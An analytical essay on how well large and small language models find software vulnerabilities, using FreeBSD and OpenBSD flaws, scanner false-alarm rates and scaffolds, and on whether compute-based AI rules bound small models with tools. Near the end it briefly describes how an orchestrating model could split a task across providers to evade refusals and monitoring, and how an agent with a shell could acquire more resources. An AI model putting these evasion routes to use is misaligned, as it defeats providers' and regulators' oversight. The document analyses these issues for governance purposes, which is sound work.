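Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a large model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to partners such as Apple and Google and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding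 Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also reported that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks, which is a separate skill from finding them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold in which Mythos worked. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the highest rated, read the code and ran the program to test for suspected flaws. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important, and human experts reviewed the most severe ones before Anthropic told the maintainers. For OpenBSD, this took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known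 in advance which run would find it.

Restricting access to Mythos protects less if cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws.

### Eight models and one function

The security company AISLE published a test of this within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, gave cheaper models the code around flaws that Anthropic had described. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws that isn't tied to any one model, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

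One of the flaws was in FreeBSD, another operating system. A function there copies data from an incoming network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data fits. All eight models Fort tried reported this flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest model whose size Fort gives, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters in total, about twice the limit for a small model, of which 3.6 billion are active.

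Fort had already done most of the searching by picking out the one flawed function from the about 7.5 million lines of code in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The prompt also included the function's purpose, which is to handle credentials from the network, and the fact that a length it uses comes from the incoming message. The models still had to notice that the function doesn't check this length, but they only had to read a few dozen lines.

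Fort acknowledges that a model searching on its own would do no better than this, but he argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. The scaffold would have to do so without knowing where the flaw is, so the test doesn't show whether it can.

### A subtler flaw in OpenBSD

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to recognise. Computers number the data they send each other to track what has arrived, and the numbering restarts from zero after reaching its maximum. OpenBSD's method of comparing two of these numbers gives wrong results when they are very far apart, and the code did not rule out that case. As a result, two conditions that should exclude each other could both be true, which would crash the machine.

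Fort graded the models' answers from A+ to F. The larger gpt-oss-120b got the A+ for explaining the whole flaw and proposing essentially the same repair that OpenBSD made. gpt-oss-20b missed every part of the flaw and got a C. Qwen3 32B, which had identified the FreeBSD flaw, described the OpenBSD code as robust and got an F.

The models had help here too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), an essay by a security tester, points out that AISLE's prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around, which is the central idea of the flaw.

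Large models were also inconsistent on this flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a separate test by the company Vidoc Security, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none.

### Repaired code and false alarms

After Fort's post appeared, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested his models on both versions. The table shows the six models he tested three times on each version, along with their OpenBSD grades.

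| Model | Total parameters | Flawed function: flaw reported | Repaired function: judged safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | not given | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |

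The first test couldn't show whether gpt-oss-20b had recognised the flaw or would have reported one anyway, because a program that called every function vulnerable would also have scored three out of three on the flawed code. The model explained the flawed version correctly, so it had understood something about the code. But a common argument it gave against the repaired version was that the length could be negative, which is wrong because the code declares the length as an unsigned type, which can't be negative.

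DeepSeek R1, which has 32 times as many parameters, made the same mistake, so size alone doesn't explain it. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. This time gpt-oss-20b was right, while gpt-oss-120b and many larger models were wrong.

False alarms matter so much because nearly all code is harmless. Suppose ten of a project's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a detector catches nine of them. The next table applies false-alarm rates from two papers to the other 9,990 functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares leading general models with a specialised one, and *Cyber-JEV* (2026) trains a detector on matched pairs of flawed and harmless code.

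| Detector | Harmless functions flagged | False alarms | False alarms per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* | 9.7% | 969 | 108 |
| Best general model in the same paper | 15% | 1,499 | 167 |
| Worst general model in the same paper | 46% | 4,595 | 511 |
| *Cyber-JEV*, ordinary training | 94.0% | 9,391 | 1,043 |
| *Cyber-JEV*, matched training | 41.5% | 4,146 | 461 |

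The papers used different test code, so the rows can't be used to rank the detectors fairly, but every rate is far too high for a scanner whose output goes straight to a person. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each report, even the 969 false alarms in the first row would take about 242 hours. Reviewers who find nothing in the first hundred reports will probably stop reading, leaving the nine real flaws in the software. According to Fort, this kind of noise ended a program that paid people to report flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

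### A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel

About a week later, Fort's *System Over Model* tested whether a scaffold could do the narrowing. His scanner, nano-analyzer, is a single Python file of about 1,700 lines that anyone can download. It gives every source file to a cheap model, so the model never has to choose where to look, and then works in three stages.

1. One call to the model produces a briefing on the file, covering what it does, where outside data enters and which areas of memory have a fixed size.
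2. A second call looks for flaws, using the briefing and worked examples of common mistakes in C, the language of most operating systems.
3. Further calls review each finding over several rounds, with the results of keyword searches through the rest of the code. A last call accepts or rejects the finding.

Fort first tried this on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, which has 1,653 lines. gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and did not report it in any of three runs on the repaired file. Without the scaffold, the same model had been wrong about the repaired function every time. This is the best evidence in the episode that a scaffold can correct a model's false alarms, but three successes in three runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 30%.

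Fort used GPT-5.4 nano, whose size OpenAI has not published, to scan the full kernel of roughly 35,000 files. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings remained after the review stage. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began committing a fix, and the security team started investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Fort's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

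Fort argues that scanning one file or the whole kernel makes no difference, because the scanner treats each file separately. That holds for finding a given flaw, but scanning more files produces more false alarms. The scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, an encryption library, and Fort doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, by a security researcher who sells a course on such methods, shows how noisy the scanner is with models that run on a home computer. It covers about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived the review stage. The researcher read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the known flaw. At that rate, the whole kernel would produce about 21,000 findings, although network code like this probably attracts more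 of them than most.

gpt-oss-20b produced 21 surviving findings, again without the known flaw. It had found the flaw, but its three reviews came out as uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the scanner dropped it. Repeating the tests changed the picture. Gemma reported the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 reviews. A single run of such a scanner therefore says little about what the model can detect.

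The researcher then added a stage in which the same model traces each finding back to see whether an attacker could reach the code. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to four. The known flaw was not among Gemma's original 30, so the researcher ran it through the new stage separately, and it passed all five times. The stage looks promising, but the researcher had read Gemma's 30 findings before designing it, so the reduction might be smaller on other code.

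### Semgrep's test with whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, tested five models on two flaws, giving them the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, none of them small. Each had eight attempts per flaw, and none described either flaw completely in any attempt.

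The results improved sharply when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together named the right function as their main finding in two of 16 attempts with the whole file, and in all 16 with the function alone. On OpenBSD, Opus missed the flaw in all eight attempts with the whole file, but recognised at least two of its three components every time with the function alone. Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts even when given only the function. These results confirm that AISLE's first test had removed much of the difficulty.

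Semgrep's whole-file result doesn't contradict the claim that a scaffold helps, because Semgrep tested models without a scaffold like Fort's. In Fort's test, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in a whole file, while Semgrep scored Opus 4.6 as missing it. Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Opus identified the right function in seven of eight attempts, but Semgrep did not count these as correct because Opus had named a different bug first. Fort's scanner accepts several findings per file and would count a correct one anywhere in the list. Fort also gave his models a briefing and examples of the kind of mistake to look for, while Semgrep gave its models one plain sentence.

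### Dividing the work

Finding a vulnerability involves choosing where to look, detecting possible flaws, filtering out false alarms and confirming the rest. Anthropic and AISLE divided these tasks differently.

| Job | Anthropic's system with Mythos | AISLE's nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | The model ranks the files | Software goes through every file |
| Detecting | The model reads the code and runs the program | The model reads one file, with a briefing and examples |
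| Filtering | Another copy of the model checks each report | The same cheap model reviews each finding several times |
| Confirming | Tests on the running program, then human experts | Human review with coding assistants, then maintainers |

Small models are bad at finding where in a project a flaw lies, a step that going through every file avoids. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects and a published description of a flaw, and asked them to find the lines where an attack would enter and take effect. They ran Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters in Claude Code. The 9-billion-parameter model located 7 of 110 easy flaws, 1 of 31 medium ones and none of 31 hard ones. The two smaller models located only easy ones. These are the only results in this comparison from models under ten billion parameters, and they are poor even though the agents had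 a description of the flaw.

Even the best of the larger models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, located only seven of the 31 hard flaws, and the 27-billion-parameter model located four. DeepSeek V4 Flash located only three when it ran in Claude Code, so the small models might also have done better in a scaffold that suited them.

Cheap models do much better at detection when they receive the right files. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 95 real flaws, naming one to seven files to examine for each. With four passes, gpt-oss-20b found 40 of the flaws and the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65. A single pass found about two-thirds as many on average, so repetition made up for some of the models' unreliability. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, and every model that had a briefing missed the same nine C flaws.

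All the researchers work for AISLE, and AISLE's own system had found all 95 flaws, so the set leaves out any that such systems miss. The models produced about four findings for each flaw they found, but ordinary scanning would probably produce more, because every set of files in the test contained a flaw and most files in ordinary scanning contain none. AISLE's *Why Legacy SAST Scanners Leave You Exposed to AI-Armed Attackers*, a sales article, cites these results and claims that fewer than 5% of the findings from the company's product are false alarms, but gives no measurements for that figure.

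The scaffold helps most with filtering, by running repeated reviews, searching for keywords and checking whether an attacker can reach the code. These stages use the same weights as the detector, so they can't remove errors the model makes every time.

Running the program is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors as they happen, and all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported were real. Running the program works best for finding memory errors. A missing permission check may not cause a crash, so someone has to know what the program should have allowed.

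A model needs more skill to set up such a test than to read a file. Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a scaffold in which several agents identify possible flaws and run code to test them. The scaffold worked with Claude models and GLM 5.1, a large open model, and found new flaws in widely used software. A smaller distilled version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow at all.

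Human experts worked at every stage, choosing the example mistakes in nano-analyzer's prompts, designing the filters, judging the surviving findings and dealing with the maintainers. Provos had to steer the model by hand to confirm the OpenBSD flaw, though later runs needed less help. Larger models may also have done some of the expert work, since Fort used coding assistants to help review his top 30 to 40 findings and doesn't name the models behind them. The confirmed FreeBSD bugs therefore show what a cheap detector can do when capable reviewers check its output.

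## Whether a small model with tools should count as bounded

Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel combined a cheap model, a scaffold and human reviewers. A legislator who wants to exempt harmless systems has to decide which of these parts to measure. One law and three proposals do this in different ways, and none bases its main limit on parameter count.

### What the rules and proposals measure

All four measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens and 10^25 after about 208 trillion. Developers already train some small models on tens of trillions of tokens, so a small model can exceed 10^24 FLOP but would still fall far short of 10^25.

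ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) recommends to the US government the approach in *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group's plan. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. One, headed "No Unbounded AIs", would ban developing or deploying a system without "a robust safety case" about its capabilities of concern. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof, and a low parameter count would help only if it were good evidence about the capabilities of concern.

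Adding tools can change a small model's status under ControlAI's plan, because a safety case for the model alone wouldn't cover the tools. ControlAI would also prohibit access to external systems or networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe. This could apply to web search and an open command line. A separate application licence covers only products built on a licensed model, so a small model below the training threshold would not need one.

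*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22.

Giving a small model tools does not count toward these limits, which apply only to processes that adjust a model's parameters. Training the model to use the tools well does count, but takes too little compute to matter. Qu and colleagues trained LiteResearcher-4B on 26,597 questions with eight attempts at each. At about 15,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the questions takes roughly 10^20 FLOP, so even twenty passes would not need an inspector's approval.

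Scher and colleagues focused on training because controls on running models would be more invasive. Their draft treaty does forbid unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But even at a tenth of their capacity, 16 H100s could do the arithmetic for about ten searches as long as LiteResearcher's each second. The treaty is aimed at superintelligence, though, so Scher and colleagues may be content to leave such agents alone.

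Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, counts much more computation. His tally for an output includes every computation that could have changed it, such as running the model, running any other model it called, and training all of them. For a distilled model, he adds the training of the teacher. The tally for Cheng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model would therefore include the training of gpt-oss-120b, which Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The tally continues back through earlier AI outputs until it reaches something a human changed significantly. If an agent reads a web page that a model wrote, that model's computation counts too, so nobody could calculate the total for a live search.

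Aguirre's accounting includes a small model's tools, but his example limits are too high for the tools to make a difference. He would prohibit training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, which is 200 times the training compute of gpt-oss-120b, and running one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

Tools matter more in Aguirre's risk tiers, which depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps or "can easily be made to" do so, and adding a scaffold is easy. A small general-purpose model could therefore fall in the tier for systems strong in two of the three properties, which requires a safety case and independent audits. Its developer could still avoid his strict liability rules by staying below a limit on computation.

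The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four in force. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, on a European Commission site, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. The Service Desk's *Recital 111* page gives autonomy and "the tools it has access to" as examples of these criteria. In its answers to common questions, the Service Desk adds that tool use can be decisive.

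Tools could therefore change a small model's status, but only if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. To be equivalent in capabilities, it would have to match the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act also regulates complete AI systems according to their use, so software that sorts job applications could count as high-risk whatever the size of the model inside it.

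The EU AI Act treats distillation differently than Aguirre does. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but doesn't mention the computation used to train the model that generates it. Generating the 16,000 trajectories that Cheng and colleagues generated with gpt-oss-120b took a few millionths of the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

| Text | Main limit | Does adding tools change a small model's status? |
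|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Licence for training above 10^25 FLOP, plus prohibitions at any size | Yes, if the safety case no longer holds or the access is unsafe |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for existing models | No |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | It can raise the risk tier, but seldom affects the compute limits |
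| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training | Only if the Commission designates the model |

### Six tools, from a calculator to another model

"Bounded" can refer to what a model's weights hold, to the computation behind each answer, or to what the whole system can do. Tools don't change the weights, so the limit on what the weights hold still applies after almost any addition. The other two limits depend on the tool.

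| Tool | Computation per answer | What the whole system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Limited, with caps on digits and calls | Limited and testable |
| Fixed corpus | Limited, with a cap on searches | Limited, though an audit of the corpus is hard |
| Live web search | Limited only on the user's side | No stable limit |
| Code with a time limit | Limited, with caps on total time and memory | Limited if the network is off and the software fixed |
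| Unrestricted shell | No limit | No limit |
| Another model | Depends on the other model | At least what the other model can do |

The developer can fully specify a calculator: the operations it offers, the number of digits it accepts and the number of calls the scaffold allows. It supplies no facts, but it can turn a model's failures into successes, for example when the model sets up sums correctly and then miscalculates. The developer therefore has to test the model with the calculator attached. The cap on calls matters too, because even a very simple device can run any program if it has unlimited steps and memory.

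A fixed corpus of documents adds a known set of facts, and a checksum can prove that nobody has altered it since the test. But a corpus can be too large for people to read in full. LiteResearcher's offline copy of the web had about 32 million pages, which would take one auditor more than 260 years to read at a minute per page and 2,000 hours a year. Software would have to do most of the audit, and it could miss passages that look harmless individually but are dangerous in combination.

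Tests with a fixed corpus should also account for the possibility that search will improve. If the agent fails because it wrote a poor query, a new search engine could remove that limit even with the same documents. Testers can guard against this by putting the best passages directly into the prompt, as Pandey tried to do with his oracle condition. If the model still fails when the passages contain the answer, better search won't help it.

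When an agent searches the live web, what it can find changes after the test, so a result from March is weak evidence of what it could find in September. Web pages can also be tools, like the date calculators that LiteResearcher found, and some offer code interpreters or chatbots. To limit the agent, a developer has to specify which sites it may open and whether it may submit forms, and the search is then no longer fully open. The list of approved sites also needs regular checks, since a site that had only articles last year may have a chatbot now.

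A scaffold can run code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network and fixed limits on time and memory. If it allows 50 ten-second runs on a processor that does 10 billion operations per second, the code can use at most 5 × 10^12 operations, about as many as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write 300 tokens. The interpreter therefore adds almost no computation. Yet a few seconds of Python were enough to count the bead necklaces that a larger model had miscounted in text, so what the operations do matters more than their number.

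The developer also has to list the installed software, since a standard optimisation program can do the hard part of a problem, as it did for Cheng and colleagues' model. The time limit should cover the whole task as well as each run, because a program can save its progress to a file and continue in the next run.

An unrestricted shell is a command line that can start any program on the computer. With network access, an agent can use it to install new tools, rent more computers if it can pay for them, and leave jobs running for days. It can also download a larger model or train its own, so the small model's weights may no longer limit what the agent knows. A test can't cover all of this, because it only shows what the agent did that time. The developer can restrict the agent's network access, passwords and budget, but then those restrictions, much more than the model's size, limit what the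 agent can do.

If a small model can call another model, it can forward a question and copy the reply, so the system can do anything the other model can do in a single reply. To bound the system, a developer would have to specify which models it may call, which versions, how often, and which tools those models may use. Testing each model separately isn't enough, because the combination may do better than any of them.

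### ToolOrchestra, a small model that directs larger ones

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained Orchestrator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to decide which tool or model should handle each part of a task. It repeats the usual cycle of thought, action and observation for up to 50 turns.

In the tests, Orchestrator could search the web or a local collection and run Python. It could also call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each, some of them specialised in mathematics or code. The five open models alone total 213 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Orchestrator has.

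Each tool, whether it is a search engine or a language model, has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. To describe a model, the researchers ran it on ten training tasks and had another model summarise what it was good at.

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for getting the right answer in the way the user prefers:

reward = Σₖ (user's weight for item k × normalised score on item k), if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

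The items are the number of calls to each tool, the correctness of the answer, the cost and the time taken. Software rescales each item to a score between 0 and 1 across a group of attempts at the same task. If the cheapest attempt costs $0.10 and the most expensive costs $0.50, the cheapest scores 1 on cost and the most expensive scores 0. A user who cares only about accuracy can set the weight for cost to zero.

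The tasks were mostly synthetic. A language model generated databases and tools in ten fields, then wrote requests and the correct sequence of tool calls for each. The researchers removed tasks that models couldn't solve in eight attempts and tasks that needed no tool calls. They also varied the available tools and their prices between tasks so that Orchestrator couldn't rely on a fixed set.

Orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, and GPT-5 scored 35.1%. Su and colleagues report that Orchestrator was 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5. It also did better than GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions, and on FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning, at about 30% of the cost. On τ²-Bench, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and used cheaper models or tools for the rest.

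GPT-5 is both the baseline and one of the tools, so these scores show that an 8-billion-parameter model can decide well when to call GPT-5, not that it can match GPT-5 on its own. The system's two-point lead is small, but if it is real, judging the system by its strongest component, GPT-5, would slightly underestimate it.

The small model could use a larger model's abilities without this training. When Su and colleagues described the tools in a prompt, an untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, whereas GPT-5 in the same role mostly called GPT-5-mini. Training mainly taught the orchestrator to be selective and save money. Anyone with a small model and a paid account for a large one can therefore quickly build a crude version of this system.

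A user could also replace GPT-5 with a newer model without changing Orchestrator's weights. Su and colleagues report that Orchestrator adapts well to tools it did not see in training, so the system would probably improve. Its ability would then depend on what other companies had released since it was last tested, and a test from the year before would be out of date.

The four texts treat such a system differently. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, connecting Orchestrator to existing models is not a training run, so the thresholds don't apply. Aguirre would count the training of every model Orchestrator calls in the computation behind each output. ControlAI would require an application licence if one of those models is licensed, as GPT-5 presumably would be. The EU could take the tools into account, but it would be designating the 8-billion-parameter model because of abilities that mostly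 belong to other companies' models.

### The case for keeping size as a limit

Supporters of a size limit can point out that small models are still bad at long tasks, which makes them less dangerous than models that usually succeed. Small models failed on nearly all the hard questions in BrowseComp-Plus and found none of the hard software flaws in Ji and colleagues' tests.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the model fails the same tasks every time. If it has a small chance of success on every task, someone who can check answers automatically can keep running it until it succeeds. If it only ever solves the same few tasks, more attempts won't help. AgentCPM-Explore's results on GAIA suggest that repeated attempts help a great deal, at least on easier questions.

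Many harmful tasks have no automatic check, and failed attempts at some of them leave evidence. An attacker can run a program against a copy of some software thousands of times in private, but can't try thousands of times to deceive the same bank clerk. Unreliability therefore limits what a model can do on some tasks and only means more attempts on others, and the model's parameter count doesn't show which tasks are which.

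Another argument is that tools don't supply insight. The agents in Ríos-García and colleagues' study lacked the reasoning for the harder chemistry tasks, even though they ran on models far larger than those discussed here. A search engine and a calculator are unlikely to give a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoning.

This argument is strongest when the toolchain contains no larger model, but it weakens over time. Bojie Li's comparison suggests that models of a fixed size are getting better at reasoning, which tools replace poorly, but hardly any better at recalling facts, which tools can supply. A size threshold based on today's reasoning scores would need frequent revision, and one based on stored facts would be a poor guide to what a model can do with search.

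Finally, a developer can close the list of tools and have someone audit it. A hospital could run a small model with a fixed set of medical guidelines, a calculator and no network, and an inspector could check all of this in a day. This is a good argument for counting some systems as bounded, but the closed list limits the system more than the model's size does, since a large model in the same installation would also have no network.

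A closed list of tools can be harder to enforce on a small model than on a large one. A company that hosts a large model controls its connections, and the website Keep the Future Human describes chips that would enforce such control in hardware. Each chip could connect only to others on an approved list, or run a set amount of computation before it needed new permission. But the proposed hardware rules apply only to big machines. ControlAI's licence for computing centres starts at 10^17 FLOP per second, Aguirre's stricter verification at 10^18, and Scher and colleagues' limit on unmonitored clusters at about 1.6 × 10^16. A laptop that can run a small model is hundreds of times below the lowest of these thresholds, and its owner can add any tool without a hosting company to detect it.

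### The case against

The main objection to a size limit is that people add tools after the regulator has decided. A regulator who had tested Wang and Huang's 4.7-billion-parameter model only in mini-swe-agent would have thought it nearly useless, although it scored almost full marks in Mingbird. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release.

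One reply is to test with the best scaffold available and leave a safety margin, which would have avoided the mistake in that example. But nobody knows how large the margin should be, because it has to cover scaffolds that don't exist yet. The decision is also hard to reverse for a model with downloadable weights, since a regulator can't recall the copies.

Training makes the problem worse because it improves how a small model uses the tools it already has. It more than doubled LiteResearcher's GAIA score without adding parameters. A regulator could treat the trained version as a new model, and ControlAI wants licences to cover modifications that enhance an approved model. That would work for a company that sells its modified model openly, but it would do little about someone who trains a copy in private, especially as the training uses too little computation to reach any of the thresholds.

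As training methods improve, a given limit on training computation also allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in four years. They propose restricting AI research partly for this reason. But their definition of the methods behind frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, so much of the work on scaffolds would presumably continue.

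Small models that borrow ability from larger ones pose the hardest problem for a size limit, but also the one with the best answer. If the law already regulates GPT-5, it doesn't need to regulate Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model that sends questions to GPT-5. OpenAI can refuse a dangerous request whether it comes from a person or from Orchestrator, and it can close the account that sent it.

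That reply holds only if the larger model's provider can see what the system is doing. An orchestrator can split a task into parts that look harmless on their own and send them to different companies. It can also use open models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama in Orchestrator's tool set, which the user can run without any provider. Regulating large models therefore covers only some of the capabilities a small model can get from other models and tools. To cover the rest, the law would have to apply to whoever assembles the system.

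### Limits on several abilities at once

A limit can be based on more than one measure. Aguirre's tiers already use three properties, and his example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows why this is useful. He classes it as strong in intelligence but not in generality, so it can be extremely good at its job without being good at much else.

A more detailed version of this idea would treat each ability as a separate dimension, such as knowledge of chemistry, writing code, persuasion or acting without supervision. Some combinations are dangerous, and others are useful but harmless. The developer would aim for a system that is strong in the abilities its job requires and demonstrably weak in those that would complete a dangerous combination. Since a scaffold can add abilities and a filter can remove them, the limits would have to apply to the whole system, not just the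 model.

An assistant that checks a company's invoices needs arithmetic, the company's contracts and some skill with language, but not the web, a shell or other models. Its developer could specify the exact model file, a calculator with a 15-digit limit, a frozen set of contracts, a maximum of 20 steps per invoice and a person who approves each payment. The specification would also limit what the assistant can affect outside its job and state how quickly someone can stop it. A small model suits this design because it has less knowledge that the job doesn't need, so its size is one piece of evidence in the safety case.

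The website Keep the Future Human suggests combining limited systems into larger ones that stay under human oversight. Each combination would need its own safety case, because joining two systems also joins their abilities. For example, an invoice checker with no network access and a search agent that can't write code are each easy to describe, but if they can exchange messages, the invoice checker has access to the web through the search agent.

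This approach also works only if useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones. This is possible for handling invoices, but not for software security, where an attacker can use the same skill as a maintainer to find a flaw. In such fields, the developer would have to rely on restricting who may use the system and on stopping it in time, which is possible only if someone notices the harm before it is irreversible.

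A specification also doesn't carry over to copies of the model file. If an employee copies the invoice checker's weights to a laptop and connects them to a shell, the copy meets none of the limits in the safety case, even though the original installation still meets them all.
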